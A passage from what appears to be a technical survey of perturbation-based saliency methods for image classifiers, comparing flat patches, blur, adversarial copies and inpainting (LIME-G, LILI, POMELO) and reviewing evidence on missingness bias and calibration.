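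The strength of a contrast change hardly matters for a linear classifier, because it multiplies all scores by the same factor, but it can matter for a classifier with a threshold. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if A's two pixels differ by more than 0.3, and 0 otherwise. They differ by 0.8 in the original image and by 0.4 after the contrast is halved, so the output stays at 1 and A scores 0. A flat patch removes the difference, so the output drops to 0 and A scores 1. Each score is correct for what it measures, since the output depends entirely on A but doesn't change when A loses a moderate amount of contrast.

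Very mild distortion causes a related problem for smooth classifiers. The path from the image to its replacement is so short that the averaged gradient in Garreau and Mardaoui's approximation reduces to the gradient at the original image. Garreau and Mardaoui avoided relying on that single gradient because it can be close to zero when a network is very confident. Mild distortion can therefore give every region a low score in the photographs that the network classifies most confidently.

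The mildest settings of Kleinlein and colleagues resemble those that other researchers choose because they should not change what an image shows. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) investigates whether a classifier's decision stays the same under small disturbances. It applies noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a 3 × 3 blur and a 10% increase in contrast, and uses a vision-language model to check whether the labels of 420 images still apply. Some of those images come from CIFAR-10 and are only 32 pixels wide, so a 3 × 3 blur covers a much larger part of the scene than it would in a 224-pixel photograph.

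A score obtained with such a weak distortion measures how sensitive the output is to a small loss of quality in one region, not the effect of removing that region. A light blur can give a low score to a region that the classifier recognises by its outline and a high score to an equally important region that it recognises by its texture. Such scores are useful for checking whether a smudged lens would affect the classifier. But Kleinlein and colleagues describe the core idea of LIME's sampling as finding out how the prediction changes when the information in a superpixel is removed, and their weaker distortions don't remove it.

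Distorted samples may also be less natural than the word "distortion" suggests. Camera shake and sensor noise usually affect a whole photograph, whereas LIME distorts about half of the superpixels and leaves the rest sharp, creating boundaries that follow the segmentation. Mild distortion keeps these boundaries faint, but strong distortion brings back part of the problem with flat patches.

Blurring parts of an image can give very different results from removing them. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tests explanations of networks that classify wafer maps, which are grids recording the state of each chip on a silicon wafer. The test hides the highest-scoring parts first and averages the class probability as more of the map is hidden. For a small Vision Transformer on 198 maps, this average was 0.221 when the hidden parts were replaced with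 black and 0.693 when they were blurred with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The paper attributes part of the difference to black removing local evidence completely while blur only smooths it. Whether a blur is realistic also depends on the kind of image. In a wafer map, black is the more natural replacement because zero already stands for the background, whereas a blur produces values between the discrete states that a real map contains.

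Researchers have also tried choosing the distortion separately for each image. *SLICE* (Bora et al., 2024), a variant of LIME, sets the standard deviation of a Gaussian blur adaptively and discards superpixels whose coefficients have an unstable sign. *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'* confirms on three datasets that SLICE's explanations are more consistent than LIME's. Since SLICE makes both changes, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the blur, and greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean that the blur hides enough of a region.

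Tokas and colleagues prepare seven altered versions of each image: a blur with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, black, white, ImageNet's average colour, noise, blurred noise, and a shift of every colour to its complement, which leaves edges, texture and brightness in place. They then keep the version whose change, as measured by a vision-language model, aligns most closely with the direction of the concept. This rule prioritises removing the concept over keeping the image realistic. But if the explainer hides one concept by shifting its colours and another by painting it black, the two scores measure different things, although users are supposed to rank them against each other.

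One of the seven also shows that describing a fill as blurred noise can be misleading. Tokas and colleagues present blurred noise as a smooth, photographically plausible fill, but their noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a wide blur averages away nearly all of its variation. This leaves an almost uniform patch with a brightness of at most about 8 out of 255, which is hard to tell from black.

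### Replacement regions from a nearly identical copy

A replacement can also look almost identical to the original and still change the classifier's output substantially. Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, used such replacements to explain classifiers that label images of faces as real or manipulated. They argue that patches, blur and noise all produce images that differ visibly from the detector's training data, so a change in the output may reflect the strangeness of the image rather than the importance of the region. For each fake image, they therefore search for a copy that looks the same to a person but that the detector labels "real", and they replace regions of the fake image with pixels from this copy.

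The replacement operator T changes every pixel of x only slightly, but the detector's output for T(x) is very different from its output for x. The trade-off between a realistic sample and a large effect on the output therefore seems to disappear. For a linear classifier, the coefficients would still add up to f(x) − f(T(x)), which is large here.

Tsigos and colleagues tried this replacement in four explainers. Besides LIME and RISE, they used SHAP, which gives each region its average contribution over different combinations of regions, and SOBOL, which estimates how much of the variation in the output each region accounts for. The test set contained 1,270 images for each of four types of fake. To grade a map, they made similar slight changes inside only its top one, two or three regions and recorded how often the detector still gave the correct label. Lower accuracy means the map had picked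 out regions the detector relies on. The last column of the table is the average reduction in accuracy over the four types of fake and the three numbers of regions, computed from the accuracies they report.

| Explainer | Usual replacement | Types of fake with better results | Further reduction in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Mean colour | 4 of 4 | 10.5 |
| SHAP | Blur | 4 of 4 | 14.2 |
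| SOBOL | Blur | 3 of 4 | 6.8 |
| RISE | Occlusion | 2 of 4 | 4.1 |

LIME with the new replacement had the best results of all eight versions. For fakes that alter the mouth region, changing its top three regions reduced the detector's accuracy from 92.4% to 5.6%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary LIME. RISE benefited least. For fakes that transfer one person's expressions to another, the detector's accuracy after changes to RISE's top three regions rose from 62.2% to 78.4% with the new replacement, so RISE's maps became worse by this measure. Searching for the copy also increased the time for one LIME explanation from 4.4 to 20.8 seconds, and for one SOBOL explanation from 0.4 to 16.9 seconds.

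The test resembles the method used to make the copies, which may favour the new replacement. Tsigos and colleagues reply that the two don't overlap, because making a copy changes the whole image and the test changes only the selected regions. This rules out reuse of the same altered image, but both steps involve searching for small changes that make the detector label an image "real". A map built from such changes will tend to highlight the regions where they work best, and maps that find those regions score better on the test. The study's only other evidence is a visual comparison of four examples, in which the new maps appear to follow the manipulated areas more closely.

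The copies also seem unlikely to solve the out-of-distribution problem. Fong and Vedaldi warned about inputs that look natural but drive a network to unexpected outputs, and noted that such images almost never occur in normal use. They designed their masks to avoid these images, whereas Tsigos and colleagues look for them on purpose. The copy also leaves the manipulation in place, so a person would still see the same altered mouth. A region's score therefore measures how much the detector's output depends on the small changes in that region, and those changes may not coincide with the traces of manipulation that the detector normally uses.

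## Filling regions with generated content

Inpainting is meant to remove a region's content completely while leaving a believable photograph. It uses a generative model, usually a neural network trained to fill holes in images. If the mask hides a bird on a lawn, the ideal result shows only lawn.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, gave the idea a precise form. An explainer wants the classifier's output for an image in which region r is unobserved. Classifiers can't process a hole, but one can average the output over everything that the hole might plausibly contain:

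f(x without r) = E[f(x with r replaced by x̂ᵣ)]

where x̂ᵣ comes from the distribution of the region's content given the rest of the image, which a generative model approximates.

The replacement now depends on the mask as well as the image. With G for the generative model, the formula for altered images becomes

x̃ = m·x + (1 − m)·G(x, m)

and the exact result for LIME's coefficients with a linear classifier no longer holds, because it required the same replacement image for every mask. If an explainer alters only one region at a time, though, the drop in a linear classifier's output is still easy to write down. It is the sum of λᵤ(xᵤ − Gᵤ) over the region's pixels, where Gᵤ is the value that the model predicts from the surroundings. A region gets a score only if it differs from the prediction. When the explainer hides a piece of a large blue sky, the model fills in the same blue and the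 piece scores about zero, even if the classifier gives blue pixels a large weight. Mean-colour patches miss uniform regions, whereas inpainting misses predictable ones, including regions with a regular texture.

In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) state that, for classifiers in general, a region gets a high score when it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. Single pixels are nearly always predictable, so Yi and colleagues score patches of 8 × 8 pixels and predict each one from the 24 × 24 area around it. They also point out that the inpainting model of Chang and colleagues fills each hole with one fixed answer instead of averaging over plausible contents. Yi and colleagues draw several candidates from their own network and average the classifier's outputs over them.

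One of their examples shows why realistic filling seemed useful. A classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.44 for a photograph of a ptarmigan. Replacing part of the background with Gaussian noise cut this to 0.16, and replacing the bird instead cut it to 0.19, so the background looked slightly more important than the bird. When they filled the background with samples from their generative network, the classifier's output hardly changed.

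### FIDO and LIME-G

FIDO, a method by Chang and colleagues, searches for a small region that keeps the class score high when an inpainting model fills in the rest of the image. Its main version uses DeepFill, a network that fills holes with texture matching the surroundings. On 50,000 ImageNet images, the smallest box around the FIDO region contained more concentrated evidence for the class with DeepFill than with a flat colour, blur or noise. However, the DeepFill boxes matched human-drawn boxes around the objects less well, with an error rate of 57.0%, compared with 50.8% to 53.1% with the other fills. Chang and colleagues expected something like this, because the region the classifier needs can be much smaller than the object.

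*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, by Agarwal and Nguyen, criticises the direction of FIDO's search, which keeps the object and fills in the rest. This requires DeepFill to generate a background from the object alone, which it was not trained to do. In their bird photographs, DeepFill added feathers and beaks to the background. They preferred to hide the object and have DeepFill extend the background into the gap. In 2020, they also added DeepFill to LIME and called the result LIME-G.

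To check whether inpainting removes an object, researchers cut the bird out of each of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and ran InceptionV3 on the results. They also measured multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), which estimates how alike two images look to people.

| Filling | Birds still classified correctly | MS-SSIM with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% | 1.000 |
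| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| DeepFill | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

DeepFill removed more evidence of the bird than blur or grey but less than noise, and it was the only one of the four to leave a natural-looking scene. The comparison somewhat favours inpainting because the masks covered the whole bird. LIME's masks usually leave parts of an object visible, and an inpainting model can use those parts to reconstruct the hidden ones.

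The explanations improved modestly. On 2,000 ImageNet images, the error in locating the object fell from 28.05% with LIME's grey filling to 26.55% with LIME-G. Blacking out pixels in order of score gave an average class probability of 0.136 for LIME and 0.117 for LIME-G, where lower is better. Agarwal and Nguyen call the two methods equal on a third measure, which crops the image to the highest-scoring area.

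LIME-G was much more repeatable. Across five runs of each method, each with 500 new random masks, the average rank correlation between the resulting maps on ImageNet rose from 0.57 to 0.67 with 50 superpixels and from 0.16 to 0.38 with 150. The supplement, *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, reports that the images that go against this trend are mostly of birds and medium-sized objects. In the examples shown, the classifier gives the inpainted samples a high probability for the original class whatever the mask hides, so the regression has little variation to fit.

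### LILI and the widened mask

In July 2026, *Inpainting Insights* introduced LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability), which updates LIME-G with a newer inpainting model, LaMa. LaMa uses Fourier transforms, which let each layer draw on the whole width of the image. This helps it fill the large, irregular holes that LIME's masks create. LaMa has only 27 million parameters. Diffusion models produce better pictures, but Lindl, Chaves and Garreau chose LaMa because LIME needs so many samples per explanation.

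Better inpainting created a new problem, because it can rebuild a masked object from pixels the mask misses. LIME's default segmentation tends to leave a thin rim of an object outside the superpixel that contains the rest of it. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but missed some of their edge pixels, and LaMa used those pixels to rebuild the fruit. The sample looked like the original, so in the surrogate's training data, "hiding" the rose hips would hardly have changed the output.

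LILI therefore widens each superpixel's mask before inpainting. It traces the superpixel's outline and adds every pixel in a small square extending m pixels in each direction from each outline point. Each mask is widened once, and the hole in a sample is the union of the widened masks of all hidden superpixels. With the wider mask, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background. In other examples, inpainting with an 8-pixel margin removed the object and sharply lowered the class probability, while inpainting with no margin left the object recognisable.

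Widening the mask makes the coefficients harder to interpret, though. Hiding a superpixel also hides a strip of each neighbour, even when the mask marks that neighbour as kept. If the classifier depends on something in the strip, part of its importance goes to the wrong superpixel. With superpixels about 22 pixels across, an 8-pixel margin on each side makes the hidden area nearly three times as large as the superpixel. LILI's regression still uses the original list of zeros and ones, which doesn't account for the overlap.

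### LILI's measurements

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau first measured how natural the samples are. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the activations in a late layer of InceptionV3. It treats each set's activations as a multidimensional bell curve and computes

FID = ‖μ − μ_g‖² + trace(Σ + Σ_g − 2(ΣΣ_g)^½)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for the real images, and μ_g and Σ_g are those for the altered ones. They compared 10,000 real images with 50,000 samples, five per image. The FID was 30.5 for LIME's mean-colour patches, 56.5 for DeepFill and 6.7 for LaMa.

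LaMa's samples are clearly closer to real photographs by FID, but FID does not measure whether the hidden content is gone. Five unaltered copies of each photograph would score essentially zero, and so would the output of an inpainting model that restored every object perfectly. A low FID can therefore support a claim that the samples are realistic, but it does not rule out the failure that the rose hips illustrate.

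DeepFill's score is a problem for LIME-G, which was meant to produce more natural samples than flat patches do. Two differences between the studies may partly explain the result. Agarwal and Nguyen compared DeepFill with grey patches, which look less like the original than mean-colour patches do. Lindl and colleagues also used a PyTorch reimplementation of DeepFill instead of the TensorFlow version that Agarwal and Nguyen ran.

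For the quality of the explanations, Lindl and colleagues used the saliency metric. It crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains every region scoring above a threshold, enlarges the crop to the classifier's input size and computes

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log p

where a is the crop's share of the image area and p the class probability for the crop. A small crop that the classifier still recognises gives a low value, which counts as good. The table gives averages over 100 ImageNet images.

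| Margin around each superpixel | LILI | LIME-G | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | −1.766 | −1.637 | −1.625 |
| 3 pixels | −1.816 | −1.699 | – |
| 5 pixels | −1.733 | −1.647 | – |
| 8 pixels | −1.692 | −1.744 | – |

The difference between LIME and the best version of LILI is 0.19. If the classifier were certain of every crop, this would correspond to a typical crop covering 16% of the image instead of 20%. The improvement is small compared with the variation between images, since the middle half of LILI's scores spans 1.07. The paper reports no significance test, and it picks the 3-pixel margin as the best of four on the same 100 images. It also scores each map at whichever of 20 thresholds gives the best result. However, all four versions of LILI had a better average than LIME, which makes it less likely that LILI came out ahead by chance.

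The metric also shows only that the highlighted rectangle is enough for the classifier once cropped and enlarged. It doesn't show whether the output for the full photograph depends on that rectangle, because the classifier might have relied on the background there. The 8-pixel margin removed the objects well in the examples but gave LILI its worst average. Either the overlap between widened masks worsens the average more than the better removal improves it, or the metric isn't sensitive to removal.

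A third test measured how much the ranking of superpixels depends on the random masks. The researchers explained each of 100 images ten times with the same segmentation and compared how the runs ranked the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients. LILI and LIME-G used a 5-pixel margin. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all ten rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. LIME averaged 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723. If there are no ties, these values correspond to average rank correlations between pairs of runs of about 0.88, 0.84 and 0.69.

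LIME-G was therefore less repeatable than LIME here but more repeatable in Agarwal and Nguyen's test. Their LIME baseline was different because it filled superpixels with grey, which drove the class probability close to zero in many samples, and used only half of LIME's default number of masks per run. They also compared whole maps, in which many unimportant regions have nearly equal scores and easily swap ranks, while Kendall's W covered only the top ten. Both results are consistent with DeepFill giving more repeatable explanations than grey patches but less repeatable ones than mean-colour patches.

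Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons why inpainting lowers repeatability. First, an inpainting model fills a hidden superpixel differently depending on what else the mask hides, whereas LIME fills it with the same colour in every sample. Second, the widened masks overlap. The varying fill can be an advantage, because if an object spans two superpixels and disappears only when both are hidden, the samples reflect this.

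Inpainting added a moderate amount of computing time. On an NVIDIA L40 graphics card, one explanation took 4.4 seconds with LIME, about 9 seconds with LIME-G and 12 to 13 seconds with LILI.

### Altering the whole image

LIME-G and LILI still hide randomly chosen superpixels. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) argues that this works poorly for features that spread over many superpixels, such as hair colour. A random mask almost never hides all the hair, and a good inpainting model will fill the gaps with the colour of the hair that is still visible. POMELO instead generates complete new versions of the image without masks, so that everything may change a little, and then works out which superpixels changed most.

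It does this with one of two generative models. A normalizing flow is a network that converts an image into a list of numbers z with a simple bell-curve distribution, and can convert any such list back into an image without loss. POMELO draws a random list z* and mixes the two,

z̃ = (1 − λ)·z + λ·z*

with random mixing factors λ that average 0.5, then converts z̃ back into an image. The other option is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. POMELO first runs the process backwards, turning the photograph into a noisy version from which the model could recover it almost exactly. It then removes the noise again but adds a little fresh randomness at each of 50 steps, so the result drifts away from the original.

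Since no superpixel is simply on or off, the surrogate needs a different input. For superpixel i, POMELO computes

rᵢ = 1 − D(xᵢ, x̃ᵢ) / (largest possible D for xᵢ)

where D adds up the absolute differences between the old and new pixel values. An unchanged superpixel has r = 1. The linear surrogate then predicts the classifier's output from these numbers instead of from zeros and ones. The number r records how far a superpixel moved but not in which direction. If a superpixel of uniform brightness 0.8 darkens to 0.6 or brightens to 1, r is 0.75 both times, although a classifier of hair colour may react in opposite ways.

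Ademi and colleagues set three requirements for a sampler. Its samples should be as likely as real images (distribution alignment). They should reach different classes and explore the classifier's behaviour in many directions (diversity). They should also stay near the original image, since the explanation concerns one prediction (locality).

These requirements conflict. A sampler that returned the original every time would be perfectly aligned and local, but the surrogate would learn nothing from its samples. Reaching other classes usually takes larger changes, which reduces locality. And if the realistic images near a photograph vary in only a few ways, a sampler has to leave the distribution to explore other kinds of variation. Ademi and colleagues balanced diversity against locality by hand, looking at samples for different settings, because a systematic search would have taken too much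 computation.

They tested the samplers on a ResNet-18 that classifies hair colour in 64 × 64 celebrity portraits. To measure distribution alignment, they used the Mahalanobis distance between each sample's internal activations and those of the training portraits, which accounts for how much those activations normally vary. A lower score means the sample is closer to the training data.

| Images | Score |
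|---|---|
| Flow | 398 |
| Real portraits not used for training | 413 |
| Diffusion | 415 |
| Diffusion-based inpainting | 418 |
| Mean colour of each superpixel | 423 |
| Blur | 496 |
| Grey | 611 |
| Unrelated small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 640 |
| Black | 717 |
| Pure noise | 1,388 |

Portraits with black patches are further from the training data than photographs of entirely different subjects are. By contrast, LIME's default mean-colour patches score only 5 points worse than inpainting, and better than blur, which is supposed to look more natural. This may be because the images are small. Each of the 65 superpixels is only about 8 pixels across, so filling it with its mean colour amounts to coarse pixelation. The gap between mean-colour patches and inpainting could be wider for larger photographs with larger superpixels.

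Ademi and colleagues measured diversity as the entropy of the classes predicted for the samples, which is highest when all five hair classes are equally common. The diffusion sampler scored highest, at 1.48. Mean-colour patches stayed close to the original but seldom changed the predicted class. Black patches did poorly on both diversity and locality, and pushed predictions towards black hair. Blur, grey and the generative samplers balanced diversity and locality reasonably well.

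The flow sampler's maps also overlapped most with hand-drawn outlines of the relevant features. Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap doesn't show what the classifier relied on, although people find such maps sensible. Their test of what the classifier relied on was inconclusive because each replacement did best when the test used the same replacement. Across repeated runs, mean colour and blur gave much more consistent maps than the generative samplers, and black gave the least consistent. Producing 1,000 samples took about 2 seconds with the simple replacements, 5 with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model. Unlike LIME's replacements, the generative samplers also need training images similar to those used to train the classifier.

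### Removing seals from drone photographs

Inpainting can also test a specific suspicion about a classifier without producing a saliency map. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined a detector that finds harbor seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They used the 44 test images in which it detected a seal with a confidence of at least 0.40. A segmentation model outlined the seals, and Stable Diffusion, a text-guided image generator, painted over them. The researchers also tried LaMa, the model LILI uses, but judged that it often left unrealistic or incomplete fills.

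Replacing the seals with ice or water eliminated every detection in 36 of the 44 images. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seals and not on the background. The removals support the claim about background better than the claim about shape, because painting over a seal also removes its colour and texture. The researchers tested the background more directly by pasting the original seals into 15 generated scenes, from beaches to offices. The detector missed them in only 42 of 660 composites, mostly on beaches, rocks and snow.

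They also asked Stable Diffusion to replace the seals with boats. It painted a plausible boat in only 20 images, and the detector labelled 10 of those boats as seals. This suggests that the detector confuses seals with other objects of similar outline or texture, which is useful to know when collecting better training data. But the result varied with details that shouldn't matter. In one case, two fills looked alike, but the detector found nothing in one and made a detection with a confidence of 0.45 in the other. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues attribute this to both the generator and the detector, and a single pair of images can't separate their effects.

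### When the generator puts the object back

As the seal study suggests, the main objection to generated content is that the explanation describes both the classifier and the generative model, because the classifier's output depends on what the generative model painted. If the generative model restores what the mask hid, the output stays the same and the region looks unimportant.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* shows how much the choice of fill can matter, using a photograph of a freight car. The classifier gave the original a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". A grey square over part of the car lowered this to 0.391. When DeepFill filled the same square, it completed the car, and the probability was 0.840. The score for that position is the drop in probability, which is 0.441 with grey and −0.008 with inpainting. Agarwal and Nguyen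 count the steadier probability as a benefit, because some of the drop with grey comes from the unnatural square. Some of the drop presumably also comes from hiding part of the car, and inpainting removes that part of the drop too.

Filling hidden regions with a generator can also make LIME assign importance to a region the classifier ignores. Suppose an object covers two superpixels, A and B, and the classifier uses only A, returning 1 if A shows its part of the object and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the inpainting model restores either half of the object when the other is visible and fills both with background when both are hidden.

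| Superpixels kept | Output with a flat patch | Output with inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, a flat patch gives A a coefficient of 1 (the average output with A kept minus the average with A hidden) and B a coefficient of 0, which is correct. With inpainting, both get 1/2 because the generator uses B to fill in A, even though the classifier never uses B. Sliding occlusion with the same generator would give both superpixels 0, because it hides only one at a time.

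POMELO can produce the same kind of error in a different way. Ademi and colleagues imagine training data in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. Their sampler would then change hair and eyes together, and the map would highlight both. If the two always change by the same proportion, ridge regression splits the effect equally between them, even for a classifier that ignores eyes. Ademi and colleagues consider this an advantage because their method explains "the model and the underlying data distribution together" and can reveal such correlations. The map is less helpful to someone who wants to know which of the two the classifier uses.

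Researchers disagree about whether a filling method should restore the object. Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 images and rated a method more highly if the classifier's probability for the original class recovered, because they reasoned that random removal shouldn't destroy the information about the class. Agarwal and Nguyen rated their methods more highly if the classifier no longer recognised the bird. The first criterion suits masks of scattered pixels, and the second suits masks that cover a whole object. LIME's masks lie between the two, so it isn't obvious which criterion should apply to them.

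Chang and colleagues accept that the generator limits the quality of the explanation, and expect this limit to shrink as generative models improve. Better models may reduce smudges, pasted feathers and other failures of realism, but they won't necessarily stop objects from being restored. If a mask hides half of a dog's face, nearly every realistic completion includes the hidden half, so a better model should restore it more reliably. LILI needed its wider mask because LaMa could make good use of a few leftover pixels.

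A wider mask removes those pixels, but the outline of the hole may still be a clue. *Task-Decoupled Image Inpainting Framework for Class-specific Object Remover* (2024) trains a network to complete partly covered objects of a single class, such as cars. When the mask has the shape of such an object, the network paints features of that class even if the scene never contained one. General-purpose models like LaMa have no such training, but Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that inpainting models informed about the class could improve their methods. If the masked superpixels follow an object's boundary, such a model could paint the object back from its silhouette alone.

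Whether a restored object makes the score wrong depends on what the score should measure. Under Chang and colleagues' definition, a low score is correct because the rest of the image already implied what was in the region, so seeing it added little. But a user may want to know whether the classifier would have given the same answer without the object, and a sample that restores the object can't show that.

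## Whether more realistic samples make better explanations

The case for blurring or inpainting a region instead of painting over it assumes that realistic samples make better explanations. Kleinlein and colleagues suggest that LIME's explanations become more robust the more its samples resemble the classifier's training images, or at least natural images in general. Their argument has four steps:

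1. Images with flat patches are out-of-distribution.
2. A classifier's response to such images reveals little about how it treats real ones.
3. Distorted images are closer to real ones.
4. A surrogate model fitted to likelier images therefore describes the classifier better.

### How unlikely patched images are

Nobody can calculate how probable a photograph is under the distribution of a classifier's training images. Kleinlein and colleagues sketch an idealised distribution in which samples with mean-colour patches lie in an unlikely region, but they don't measure this. Other researchers have used a network's internal activations as a stand-in for probability, and their results depend on the patch colour. Black patches did badly in POMELO's tests. Mean-colour patches came close to inpainting in those tests but fell well behind LaMa, an inpainting model, in LILI's. The claim that patched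 samples are improbable is therefore well supported for black patches but less certain for mean-colour patches, LIME's default.

Whether more realistic samples make better explanations also depends on the classifier's training data. Images with black squares are out-of-distribution only if the training set lacks them, and developers can add such images.

### Missingness bias

The best-known evidence that classifiers respond strangely to patched images comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). It uses the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by the patches themselves rather than by what they hide. Its main experiment compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a Vision Transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet images. The researchers removed squares of 16 × 16 pixels, of which a 224 × 224 image contains 196, either in random order or starting with the most or the least salient.

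For ResNet-50, the researchers painted the removed squares black. A Vision Transformer converts each square tile into a list of numbers called a token, and its later layers accept any number of tokens, so for ViT-S the researchers could leave out the tokens of the removed squares.

When half of the squares were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its top prediction changed quickly even when the least salient squares were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original, as measured with WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. LIME's default masks alter about half of the image, so most of its samples would be well past that point. ViT-S usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class.

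This comparison changes both the network and the way of removing squares. A further experiment separates the two by giving ViT-S black squares as well. ViT-S still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with missing tokens, so the type of network matters a good deal. In their own experiments on photographs, Kleinlein and colleagues tested their sampler on a Vision Transformer, a kind of classifier less affected by the problem the sampler is meant to solve.

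Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out made its predictions much more stable. The bias was also smaller with very large squares, but removing 50 irregular superpixels from images that had more than 130 still produced a strong bias. Replacing black with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random pixels made little difference.

Two experiments tested how missingness bias affects LIME. In one, the researchers explained each prediction eight times, each with a different patch colour (black, white and the six fully saturated colours), and compared the top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed hardly more than random ones would. Missingness bias is probably not the only cause, because a linear classifier, which has no such bias, also gives different scores for black and white patches. But that effect alone would not be expected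 to reduce agreement almost to chance.

The other experiment removed each map's top regions and counted how many predictions changed. The researchers compared ResNet-50's own LIME map with a random map and with LIME maps from ViT-S and a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start. Removing the top regions changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate for all four maps. The researchers attribute this mainly to bias in the test. The test also removes regions by blacking them out, so the result doesn't prove that ResNet-50's LIME map was no better than random. With the retrained ResNet-50, the network's own map did best.

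These experiments show that many of a convolutional network's responses to patched images reflect the patches. Classifiers can also be overconfident about unrealistic images. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites the finding that a classifier of handwritten digits can be 91% confident about an image of pure noise. Developers can also build a classifier to behave differently on patched images, so that its explanations hide what it does on real ones.

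### Whether distorted images are closer to real ones

Distortions that are common in photographs may be uncommon in a classifier's training set. Engineers use blur, noise and low contrast to test the robustness of image classifiers because these distortions tend to reduce accuracy. A blurred superpixel may look natural to a person and still be out-of-distribution for the classifier.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* tests a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. ResNet-50 still showed missingness bias, but less than with flat colours. The smaller bias may only reflect weaker removal rather than greater realism, because the researchers could still roughly tell what an image showed after blurring all of it. If the classifier can also still recognise the object, its prediction is less likely to change.

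Calibration provides a second line of evidence. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the images to which it gives a 90% probability for some class belong to that class. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) measures the calibration error of four ImageNet classifiers on altered images. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual class frequencies and the stated probabilities, which is 0 for perfect calibration. A two-class classifier that is always 90% confident has an error of 0.04 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.31 if it is right 60%.

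The table gives the largest error at any perturbation level (the fraction of features altered). DenseNet121 is a convolutional network, and SigLIP matches images with text descriptions.

| Classifier | Regions set to zero | Regions blurred |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.416 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.071 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.262 | 0.037 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.055 |

Blur reduced the error by more than 70% for three of the classifiers but made no difference for ResNet-50. Much of ResNet-50's error seems unrelated to altered images, because a correction fitted to clean photographs cut it to 0.181 with zeros and 0.166 with blur. Even after this correction, blur had almost no advantage over zeros.

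Blur can therefore bring outputs closer to normal behaviour for some classifiers, but not all. Here too, part of the advantage may come from leaving the object visible.

### The two-moons experiment

Kleinlein and colleagues tested the last step of the argument on artificial data, where they could sample from the true distribution. They used the standard two moons dataset, whose points form two interlocking crescents in a plane, one for each class. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, so that no straight line separates the classes, and trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

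They then chose 50 test points to explain. Around each one, they drew samples evenly from a square that extends 0.2 in every direction, then used a quantile transform to shift the samples step by step towards the true distribution. The transform estimates how the real data are spread from a set of cut points and stretches the evenly spread samples to match. They used between 2 and 100 cut points, and the estimate becomes more accurate with more of them.

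At each step, they fitted a ridge regression to the forest's outputs and measured how far its coefficients were from those of a surrogate fitted to real data from the same square. They also measured the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the real data, which is the average distance the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. Averaged over the 50 points, both distances fell as the number of cut points rose, so surrogates fitted to more realistic samples were closer to the one fitted to real data.

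This is close to true by construction. If the samples are many and have equal weights, and the ridge penalty is negligible, the surrogate's slopes are

b = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x))

where the covariances are taken over the samples. The classifier f is the same throughout, so the slopes depend only on how the samples are distributed. Samples with the same distribution as the real data must give the same slopes as the real data.

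A classifier with a single input x and output x² shows the problem. Suppose someone explains its output at x = 0.5 by fitting a straight line, the surrogate, to samples. If the samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line has a slope of 1. If nearly all real data in this range are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, matching the samples to the real data raises the slope to about 1.6. If the real data were spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 instead, the slope would fall to 0.4. In both cases, more realistic samples bring the surrogate closer to one fitted to real data, whatever slope that one has.

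The target isn't obviously the better explanation, either. At x = 0.5, the output changes at a rate of exactly 1, the slope that the evenly spread samples gave. The line with a slope of 1.6 predicts the output better for typical real data but overstates how strongly the output responds to a small change at x = 0.5.

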